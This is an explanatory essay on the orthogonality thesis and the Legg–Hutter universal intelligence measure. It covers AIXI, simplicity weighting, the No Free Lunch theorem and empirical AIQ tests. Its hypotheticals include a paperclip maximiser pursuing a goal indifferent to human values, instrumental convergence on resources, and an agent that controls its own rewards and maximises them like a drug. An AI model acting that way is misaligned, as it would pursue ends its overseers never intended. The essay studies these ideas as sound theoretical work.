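# Goal-independent definitions of intelligence and the orthogonality thesis

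## The orthogonality thesis and three ways to define intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so an agent of almost any ability could have almost any aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He immediately restated it more cautiously, saying that in principle an agent at almost every level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry. On a graph with two axes at right angles, a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

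The thesis matters for AI risk because, if it is true, people who build a highly capable machine cannot assume that its intelligence will give it good intentions.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, Stuart Armstrong finds it "surprisingly common" to argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. One of his examples is A. Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of every other. An earlier draft with the same title describes the view Armstrong opposes more bluntly, as the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality".

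The thesis is only about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. He also thinks a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions will bring about a given result. He avoids the bare word "rationality" because some philosophers build norms into it. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, a preference Parfit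 thought irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man might still plan superbly and so count as intelligent under Bostrom's definition. Likewise, Bostrom holds that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could be an excellent planner and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If he was right, no amount of knowledge would produce a goal by itself, which would support the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom notes that the thesis would hold even if Hume was wrong, provided that some agents had standing desires strong enough to override whatever their beliefs recommend.

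### An agent that wants paperclips

The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. A modest version is a program that runs a workshop with a bending machine and a supply of wire.

The program is an agent, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines as an entity that perceives and acts. People, corporations and thermostats all qualify. The program's environment is everything it deals with (the machine, the wire, the suppliers). Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe the agent and environment as taking turns. The environment sends an observation, such as "three spools left", and the agent responds with an action, such as "order fifty more". The record of these exchanges so far is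 the history. Mathematically, an agent is just a rule, called its policy, that takes any history and returns the next action or a probability for each possible next action. The framework leaves out how the agent works inside, so two programs with different code but the same policy count as the same agent.

Along with each observation, the environment sends a reward, a number that Legg and Hutter keep between 0 and 1. In the workshop, a sensor over the tray might send 1 when a good paperclip drops and 0 otherwise. They use rewards because they can't assume that a machine will understand spoken instructions. People train dogs with treats for the same reason. The agent's job is always to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter concede that "in a sense its goal is fixed", though what earns the reward can be anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

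A utility function is a rule that gives a number to each possible outcome, and it represents a final goal. Suppose the program has to choose between a reliable machine that will certainly make 1,000 paperclips and a temperamental one with an even chance of making 3,000 or none. If utility is simply the number of paperclips, the reliable machine has an expected utility of 1,000 and the temperamental one 1,500, so the program picks the temperamental one. If the goal is instead to have 1,000 paperclips, with no use for any more, the temperamental machine's expected utility falls to 500, and the program picks the reliable one. The forecasts and the method of calculation are the same in both cases. Bostrom has this kind of separation between goals and reasoning in mind when he writes that a search for good plans can serve any goal. As Russell recounts, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed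 that any agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) acts as though it were maximising a utility function, even if it has no component labelled as one.

Maximising reward can differ from maximising utility. If the sensor jams and sends 1 forever, an agent that wants reward gets as much as it can, while an agent that wants paperclips gains nothing. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of Hutter's idealised reward-maximising agent AIXI, is formulated so that it can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. He thinks it would be hard to rework AIXI-tl to care about objects in the world.

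Under Armstrong's informal test, which doesn't refer to feelings, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, the workshop program wants paperclips if it keeps producing them when wire is scarce, when the machine breaks down and when the supplier goes bankrupt. It also seeks wire and money, but only as means. Bostrom's separate thesis of instrumental convergence holds that many different final goals lead to similar intermediate goals like these. The orthogonality thesis is only about final goals.

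### What the thesis has to leave out

Armstrong begins his defence by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One group of exceptions consists of goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent whose final goal is to be much less efficient might start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent to begin with. The reference can be indirect, as with an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. (A Gödel statement of a formal system is a sentence that the system itself cannot prove.) Each time this agent became more intelligent, it would have a different statement to prove.

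The other exceptions are goals too complex for the agent to store or consult. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks the goal. Bostrom had mentioned both kinds of exception more briefly, noting that complex motivations make demands on memory and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent.

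Armstrong defends a restricted thesis, that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. The paperclip goal meets both conditions because it is short to state and does not refer to the agent's own mind. Armstrong mentions only high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent. He also drops Bostrom's "freely vary" and claims only that such agents can exist, since free variation would be hard to define. For machines that people could actually build, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. He thinks this version keeps nearly all of the practical implications, and that seems right.

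*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two readings of the thesis. The strong reading holds that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, while the weak reading holds only that nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's environment, so they count only against the strong reading.

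### Three families of definition

All of this more or less takes the word "intelligence" for granted. Researchers define it differently, and the important difference here is whose goals count.

Own-goal definitions measure how well an agent achieves the goal it has. Russell writes that the field of AI settled on one such definition, by which a machine is more intelligent the more its actions "can be expected to achieve its objectives". Legg and Hutter quote a version for people from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who defines intelligence as skill at getting whatever one wants out of life, whether that is good grades or a career as a basketball player or musician.

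Goal-averaged definitions measure an agent against many goals that somebody else sets. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. They based the informal wording on what ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, had in common. One of the ten was Sternberg's, but they replaced his "whatever you want" with "goals" in general. A person who excels at the one thing she cares about and ignores everything else would score very differently under the two definitions.

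Goal-free definitions describe intelligence without mentioning a goal. Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and V. A. C. Henmon defined it in 1921 as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed. Legg and Hutter criticize both. They say Terman's definition only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, and Henmon's raises the question of whether a library is intelligent. They accept that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective to apply its intelligence to, but they set this possibility aside, arguing that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. Their argument is a good reason for a test to involve goals, but it does not show that a goal-free definition is confused.

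Three examiners could each grade the paperclip program by a different definition of intelligence. An own-goal examiner would compare how many paperclips it made with how many it could have made. A goal-averaged examiner would test it in thousands of other environments, where reward comes from winning at chess or sorting mail, and average the results. A goal-free examiner might ask it to forecast the price of wire and ignore what it did with the forecast.

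Bostrom's own definition does not fit neatly into any one family. It includes skill at prediction, which needs no goal, and means-ends reasoning, which could serve either the agent's own ends or any end it is given. The phrase "in general" seems to suggest the latter. Whether the wider argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in a single sense is disputed, as the title of *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) indicates.

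### When a claim is true by definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates truth by definition with the sentences "Pediatricians are doctors" and "Pediatricians are rich." Anyone who knows what "pediatrician" means can tell that the first is true, but checking the second requires finding out what pediatricians earn. The logician Gottlob Frege turned this into a procedure of replacing the word with its definition. The first sentence then becomes "Doctors who specialise in children are doctors", which is true by logic alone. Some philosophers, most notably W. V. O. Quine, have doubted that the distinction between the two kinds of sentence is sharp, but the procedure is useful even if it isn't.

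The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Under that definition, the sentence "intelligence tests measure intelligence" is true whether or not the tests are any good.

Applied to Bostrom's sentence, the procedure can end in three ways, and in two of them the definitions settle whether the thesis is true. The thesis is true by construction if "intelligence" means the quality of the part of a program that forecasts and searches, and "final goal" means whatever utility function someone plugs into that part. Any level of intelligence then goes with any goal, because one can always plug in a different function. Armstrong grants that the thesis is trivial for agents built on this plan. The thesis is false by construction under the "thick" definitions that some philosophers favour, which don't count an agent with unreasonable ends as intelligent. Yudkowsky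 replies that if an agent can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture the output of a star), it makes no practical difference whether anyone calls it intelligent.

The thesis may instead turn out to be vacuous or impossible to state, because it requires that both intelligence and final goals can vary. If a definition stipulates that every agent in its scope has the same final goal, "any final goal" refers to only one goal, and the thesis is vacuous. If a definition scores policies but has no way to specify which goal a policy serves, the thesis can't be stated in its terms. Legg and Hutter concede that the agent's goal is in a sense fixed, which raises this worry about their own framework.

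A definition can also leave the thesis open to evidence. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". He asks readers to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a given policy would produce, or searching for a policy that produces many. The weak form of the thesis is that, since those questions are tractable, some possible agent pursues paperclips without being paid, because it wants them. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and can be at least as good at the job as an equally able mind working for the money. This could turn out to be false, for example if an agent could keep valuing paperclips only through some defect of self-reflection that also made it worse at thinking.

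Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues for a drawback of roughly this kind. He points out that large language models absorb knowledge and values together from human writing. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory will not propose feeding people into it, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems. This does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that agents with a given combination of intelligence and goals are possible, because examples of agents without that combination do not show that no agent could have it.

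Heylighen also argues that an agent that judged every option solely by its effect on one utility function would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the few considerations that matter from an endless supply. Termites, sunspots, nesting birds and software bugs could all obstruct paperclip production, and no computer could work through every such obstacle. In his view, humans and language models cope because a mass of learned values filters the options beforehand, so an agent without those values would be less intelligent, even at making paperclips. If he is right, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false. But someone paid by Yudkowsky's aliens to make paperclips would use ordinary judgement about which obstacles matter, without listing them all, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same judgement to get them. Heylighen would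 have to show that the filter stops working without human values, and he can't do that just by pointing out that language models acquire the filter and the values together.

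## The Legg–Hutter measure, step by step

Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", is too loose to rank two agents. Someone applying it would have to decide how quickly an agent must succeed, which environments to include, and how to combine a result at chess with a result at sorting mail. Legg and Hutter make these decisions one at a time and arrive at an equation for what they call universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon).

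### What the psychologists agreed on

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions, including Alfred Binet's "faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances", W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and W. V. Bingham's ability "to solve new problems". They find the same elements in these definitions. A person deals with something outside herself, she can succeed or fail at it, which implies a goal, and she has to learn, which implies that she doesn't know beforehand what she will face. The formula covers many environments because of this need to learn. If an agent's designers knew the one environment it would ever meet, they could build in the right behavior and the agent wouldn't need to learn.

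Legg and Hutter leave specific mental abilities and efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, though both are common in other definitions. A statement signed by 52 experts had listed abilities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, because a machine might succeed through abilities that people lack. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had included efficiency in his definition. Legg and Hutter point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They do care how fast an agent learns from experience, since an agent that blindly tries one solution after another may eventually succeed without much intelligence.

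### Scoring an agent in one environment

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar if the guess is right. The environment is the coin-tossing system, defined mathematically as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and a guess of 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time, so always guessing 1 is the best policy. But a cleverer agent would count the heads and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

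Doing well over a long game is harder to define. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. The usual way to settle such cases is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it comes in ten rounds and about 0.004 if it comes in a hundred. An agent that discounts at this rate will not plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, which is too short for some tasks, and any other fixed factor also sets a limit that is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter also wanted one definition of intelligence, and this method would give a different one for every discount factor.

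Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward, over all future rounds, can never exceed 1. An environment that gives at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on qualifies. The rewards can then be added up directly. Legg and Hutter write π for the agent's policy and μ for the environment, and the agent's value V(π, μ) is its expected total reward, a number from 0 to 1. They say that the environment's rewards now have the preference between early and late "already factored in". The choice between the fast starter and the patient explorer remains, but it now depends on how many environments give rewards early, how many give them late, and how much each environment counts.

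### Which environments to include

Legg and Hutter want the range of environments to be as wide as possible. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The widest class would contain every probability rule of the right form, but some of these have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test. They therefore keep only the computable rules, those whose probabilities a program can calculate.

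This restriction still allows environments that involve chance, because the rule "heads with probability one half" is computable even though the outcomes of the coin tosses are not. Some people object that the universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known physical law violates the restriction, and that quantum computers cannot calculate anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time.

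The remaining step is to average the agent's values over all these environments. A plain average is impossible because there are infinitely many of them. Equal weights above zero would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. Some environments therefore have to count for more than others.

### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter choose the weights by looking at the problem from the agent's side. An agent never sees the rule behind its environment, only a history that many different rules could have produced. People taking an intelligence test are in the same position when they have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but then gives 58. People prefer 10 because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation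 consistent with the evidence, and 10 is scored as the correct answer.

A sensible preference can still lead to a bad outcome. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, unaware that on the thirteenth round the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no on that round and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure should reward the choices most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. A measure can do this by averaging over many environments, rather than using only one, and giving simple environments more weight, because agents that expect simple patterns then do well overall.

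Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of random coin tosses has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Program lengths depend on the computer that runs them, so Legg and Hutter fix one universal computer, the reference machine. Switching to another universal machine changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, however complex the object is.

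Each environment then gets the weight 2^(−K), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives an intuitive reason for this choice. If someone typed a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular ten-bit program would be 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. Weighting by length is therefore close to treating all programs evenly and running one typed at random. On the reference machine, no complete program can also be the beginning of a longer one, so that it is clear where each program ends. This condition also guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1. Such a weighting is a universal prior, meaning that every computable environment gets some weight and environments with shorter programs get more.

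Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is a principle for choosing between models of the environment, and a model can be simple whether or not the environment is easy to do well in. Weighting by difficulty might seem more natural, since psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to cope with complexity, but a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one with a rich web of connections between what the agent does and what it sees, but with the maximum reward whatever happens, so that doing nothing is an optimal policy. Go, on the other hand, has a short list of rules but is extremely difficult. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex. Environments that give every agent the same reward don't affect comparisons between agents, because they add the same amount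 to every score.

### The formula and a small example

Putting the pieces together gives

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within 1, and the weight multiplies the agent's value in each. No goal appears in the formula, because the goal is folded into the environment, which decides what to reward.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist scores perfectly in the most complex one and gets zero in the others. A generalist does fairly well in the two simpler ones and poorly in the third.

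| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.03125 | 0.23125 |

The generalist's score is 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.00625 = 0.23125, more than seven times the specialist's. The specialist already gets the maximum value in its one environment, so it can raise its score only by learning to do something else. An agent with a value of 0.125 in the simplest environment and zero everywhere else would tie with the specialist.

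### Ranking agents, from random choice to AIXI

Deep Blue is much like the specialist. It plays superb chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. They conclude the same about an agent that acts at random, though it does earn some reward in generous environments.

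They rank both below a very simple learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random the other 10%. Almost any environment has some regularity this learner can use.

Two small environments show what the simple learner lacks. In the first, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one, so it does best by alternating between "up" and "down". The simple learner never learns this because its table doesn't record past actions, but a learner that also records the last two rounds does. The second environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round. Climbing gives none, but sliding down in the next round gives a much larger one. From the bottom, resting for two rounds earns about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding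 earns 0.25. Only a learner that adds up the next two rewards before choosing will climb on purpose. Legg and Hutter rank this learner highest of the three, followed by the one with the longer memory and then the simple one.

Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking on the grounds that the learner with the longer memory can adapt to any pattern the simple learner can, so in general it should score higher. Their argument leaves out the extra time it takes to fill a bigger table. Where the simple table is enough, the simple learner may learn the pattern sooner, which matters in an environment whose rewards halve every round, because nearly all the reward comes early. Legg and Hutter do say that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher. They are also unsure how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they think some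 machine learning algorithms might do about as well.

AIXI ranks highest on the measure. It is an idealised agent that Hutter had described before he and Legg proposed the measure. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) describe AIXI as a combination of Solomonoff induction and planning. Solomonoff induction predicts by considering every program consistent with the evidence and favouring shorter ones. AIXI plans by choosing the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that its later choices will be equally good.

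*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) shows that Υ equals the agent's expected reward in a single mixed environment. This mixed environment randomly selects an ordinary environment, with probability equal to its weight, and the agent then acts in it without being told which one was selected. If the weights add up to less than 1, there is some chance that no environment is selected and the agent gets no reward. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes expected reward in this mixed environment, so it has the highest Υ.

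In the three-environment example, the starting odds are 8 to 4 to 1 in favour of the simplest. Suppose the first observation rules out the simplest environment. The odds on the other two are now 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. Suppose also that one course of action would earn 0.5 in the likelier environment and nothing in the other, while a second would earn nothing in the likelier environment and 1 in the other. Their expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.2, so AIXI takes the first course, even though the second could earn more.

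AIXI's place at the top is therefore no evidence that the formula captures intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from a ranking that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. Hutter separately proved that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in every environment where any general agent's performance could do so. That theorem is better evidence that a high score means something.

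### What the measure is for

IQ scores compare a person with a population whose average score is fixed at 100. Legg and Hutter thought this would work badly for machines, whose abilities may differ by many orders of magnitude and whose population changes with every advance in technology. They wanted one absolute scale for anything from a fly to a learning algorithm to AIXI.

But nobody can calculate a score on that scale exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that finding the best agent is also undecidable, even if a policy within a small fixed margin of the best is good enough.

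Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, and they think definitions and tests serve different purposes. They compare the situation to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, and no amount of checking can prove that a sequence has none. If they had instead defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of checks, anybody could construct a patterned sequence that passes them. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to define the ideal clearly and then look for better tests of it. In the meantime, the definition is useful for reasoning about agents that have a precise mathematical description, as in the ranking of the simple learners.

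### Look-up tables

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table. The table would be far too large to build, but the machine is logically possible and would seem intelligent to anyone talking to it. Block argued that a machine could therefore pass a test of outward behaviour without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection could be raised against their measure, but answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems.

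The objection applies to Υ more directly than this reply suggests. The weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments carries nearly all of the total weight. The total reward in each of these environments is capped, so AIXI expects to receive nearly all of its reward there within some finite number of rounds. A finite table of AIXI's choices for those rounds would therefore score almost as well as AIXI itself, and larger tables could come arbitrarily close. Such a table exists, although nobody could work out which one it is. Anyone who thinks that no table could be intelligent has to say that Υ measures something other than intelligence. Legg and Hutter would reply, correctly, that the table has all the useful abilities they set out to define. The disagreement is then about whether "intelligence" should mean those abilities or the way an agent comes by them.

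### The No Free Lunch theorem

Another critic, Edmonds, argued that David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. The theorem concerns methods that search for the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point at a time. Wolpert and Macready proved that if every possible function is equally likely, all such methods do equally well on average, provided they never test the same point twice.

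A case with three boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible arrangements. If a searcher opens the first box and finds a 1, four arrangements are still possible. The second box holds a 1 in two of them and a 0 in the other two, so opening the first box gives no information about the second. The same is true with a million boxes, so no searcher, however clever, can learn anything about the unopened boxes from the ones it has opened.

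Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem needs a uniform average over the possibilities, which Υ does not use. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, go further and call the assumption that any observation is equally possible at any point "misguided", because it amounts to denying that the world has any structure.

Everitt and colleagues later checked the reply for search problems and found it correct, though the advantage it allows is limited. They consider functions that are 0 everywhere except at a single point. If that point is first on the list, a short program can describe the function. If it is a typical point out of a million, the program has to include its location, which takes about 20 bits. Under a universal prior the first function is more likely than the second, so a searcher does better by trying the easily described points first, and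 some search methods do beat others.

The gain is small in the long run because even the hard-to-find needles are simple. Describing one takes twenty bits plus a fixed overhead, whereas a typical arrangement of a million 0s and 1s takes a million bits. Needle functions therefore keep a good deal of weight under the prior, and no search method can find a needle except by testing points. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any search method, the expected number of tests grows in proportion to the number of points, so better methods can only reduce the proportion. They add that the minimum proportion in their proof may be minute (for a method that takes 100 bits to describe, it is of the order of 2^(−100)), so the differences between methods could still be very large. These results are about finding a maximum and don't transfer directly to Υ, which covers interactive environments of every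 kind, but they support Legg and Hutter's point that simple problems can be hard.

Legg and Hutter wondered whether a more general theorem might limit how intelligent a computable agent can be on their definition. No such limit can lie below AIXI's score, because a finite table of AIXI's choices is a computable agent, and a large enough table scores as close to AIXI as anyone likes. Machines small enough to build may still have a much lower limit.

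### A test by random sampling

Four years after the definition, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned it into a test that a computer could run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test uses the idea of typing programs by coin toss. A computer generates random programs and treats each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often in exactly the right proportion, so the test doesn't need to calculate any complexities. The agent's estimated score is its unweighted average over the sample. An earlier test, based on predicting sequences, did calculate complexities, and doing so for a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion others.

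Legg and Veness used BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine and added a ninth symbol that writes a random value. In each round, an environment program read the agent's recent actions and wrote an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, which removed programs that run forever but also some legitimate environments. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. They also replaced the cap on total reward with episodes of a fixed length. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

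They compared six agents. Random chose its actions at random, and Freq tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, developed by Veness and colleagues, approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures. All the agents except MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run, played in 10,000 sampled environments.

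The Random agent scored zero, as intended. In episodes of 100,000 rounds the other agents ranked, from lowest to highest, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. They published the scores as curves with error bars and drew their conclusions from the ranking. In shorter episodes every agent did worse, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its more complex model took longer to learn. An agent that is eventually more powerful can therefore score lower in short episodes, which is the gap in the argument about the simple learners and their tables. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations to plan with consistently raised its score.

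Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols on the tape and the order of the outputs, and the ranking still held. They acknowledged that such experiments can show only that a test of intelligence behaves as expected, not that it is correct. Here, the expectation was their own judgement of which agents were smarter.

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský repeated the experiments. His results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of available actions also made some difference, whereas Legg and Veness had found none. He judged the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and to the choice of reference machine, and perhaps not complex enough to separate agents clearly. In a review published the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial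 Systems*, he still thought it the most suitable candidate at the time for a practical test of artificial systems.

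## How the measure scores an agent with a goal of its own

Universal intelligence (Υ) counts only reward, so an agent that wants something else gets no credit for achieving it, however skilfully it does so. The measure can look neutral between goals because the environments in its sum reward winning at chess, sorting mail, making paperclips and anything else that a program can check. This variety might suggest that an agent could have any final goal and still score well, as the orthogonality thesis requires.

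### Why the goal is in the environment

Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent but rejected this because it "limits each agent to just one goal". Instead, their agent is built only to pursue reward, and the environment determines what earns it. They compare this to training an animal. A dog's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always wants treats, but flexible in the broader sense that the trainer can choose which tricks earn them.

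The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so the narrow sense is the relevant one. A dog that sits for a biscuit doesn't want to sit for its own sake, and it will stop if sitting no longer earns biscuits. Likewise, an agent that makes paperclips because its environment rewards them will stop when the environment starts rewarding something else. Moving such an agent to another environment changes what it has to do to get reward, but not its final goal.

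Legg and Hutter later concede that this arrangement is a simplification, in reply to people who found the cap on total reward unrealistic. A game can have a cap, but the universe doesn't hand out rewards at all, and Legg and Hutter agree that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. In people this interpretation happens inside, as with the pain of touching something hot, so perhaps reward should be part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They conclude that a more accurate framework would have an agent, an environment and "a separate goal system" that rewards the agent according to the state of the environment. For their purposes, they think it is enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment.

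Including the goal system in the environment makes the formula simpler, but it removes the separation between them that the orthogonality thesis depends on. With a separate goal system, one could keep the same agent and workshop, replace a goal system that rewards paperclips with one that rewards a clean floor, and ask whether an agent of any ability can go with any goal system. When the goal system is part of the environment, the paperclip workshop and the clean-floor workshop are two different environments. Υ includes the agent's results in both, and neither goal belongs to the agent.

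### A maximiser and its twin

Legg and Hutter say that the least intelligent agent would be one that acts at random, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an agent that does try to perform badly, which they call AIXI's "twin sister". It considers the same possible environments as AIXI and gives them the same weights, but chooses the actions with the lowest expected reward instead of the highest. By definition, it gets the lowest possible score.

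Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure in which every reward is between 0 and 1 and later rewards are discounted, so all scores are also between 0 and 1. Even the twin scores slightly above 0, because one of the computable environments gives a reward of 1 forever, whatever the agent does. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a reward maximiser. Leike and Hutter conclude that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high.

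Under Bostrom's definition, AIXI and its twin are equally intelligent because they are equally good at prediction and planning. They differ only in their goals, yet Υ puts AIXI at the top of the scale and its twin at the bottom. This is already a problem for any attempt to state the orthogonality thesis in terms of Υ.

### An agent that ignores reward

Few people worry about machines that want to minimise reward, so the paperclip agent, which is indifferent to reward, is a more useful test. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) calculate this agent's score in a version of the measure that also allows negative rewards, or punishments.

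Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each of four rounds. The left button makes a paperclip and the right button does nothing. The agent is in one of two workshops, which the measure weights equally. In the ordinary workshop, each left press earns 0.25 and each right press earns −0.25. The mirror workshop reverses these rewards. The agent can't tell which workshop it is in until it receives its first reward. The reward maximiser, the reward minimiser and the paperclip agent all press left first.

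| Agent | Ordinary workshop | Mirror workshop | Average score | Paperclips made in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Reward minimiser | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | 5 |
| Paperclip agent (always left) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
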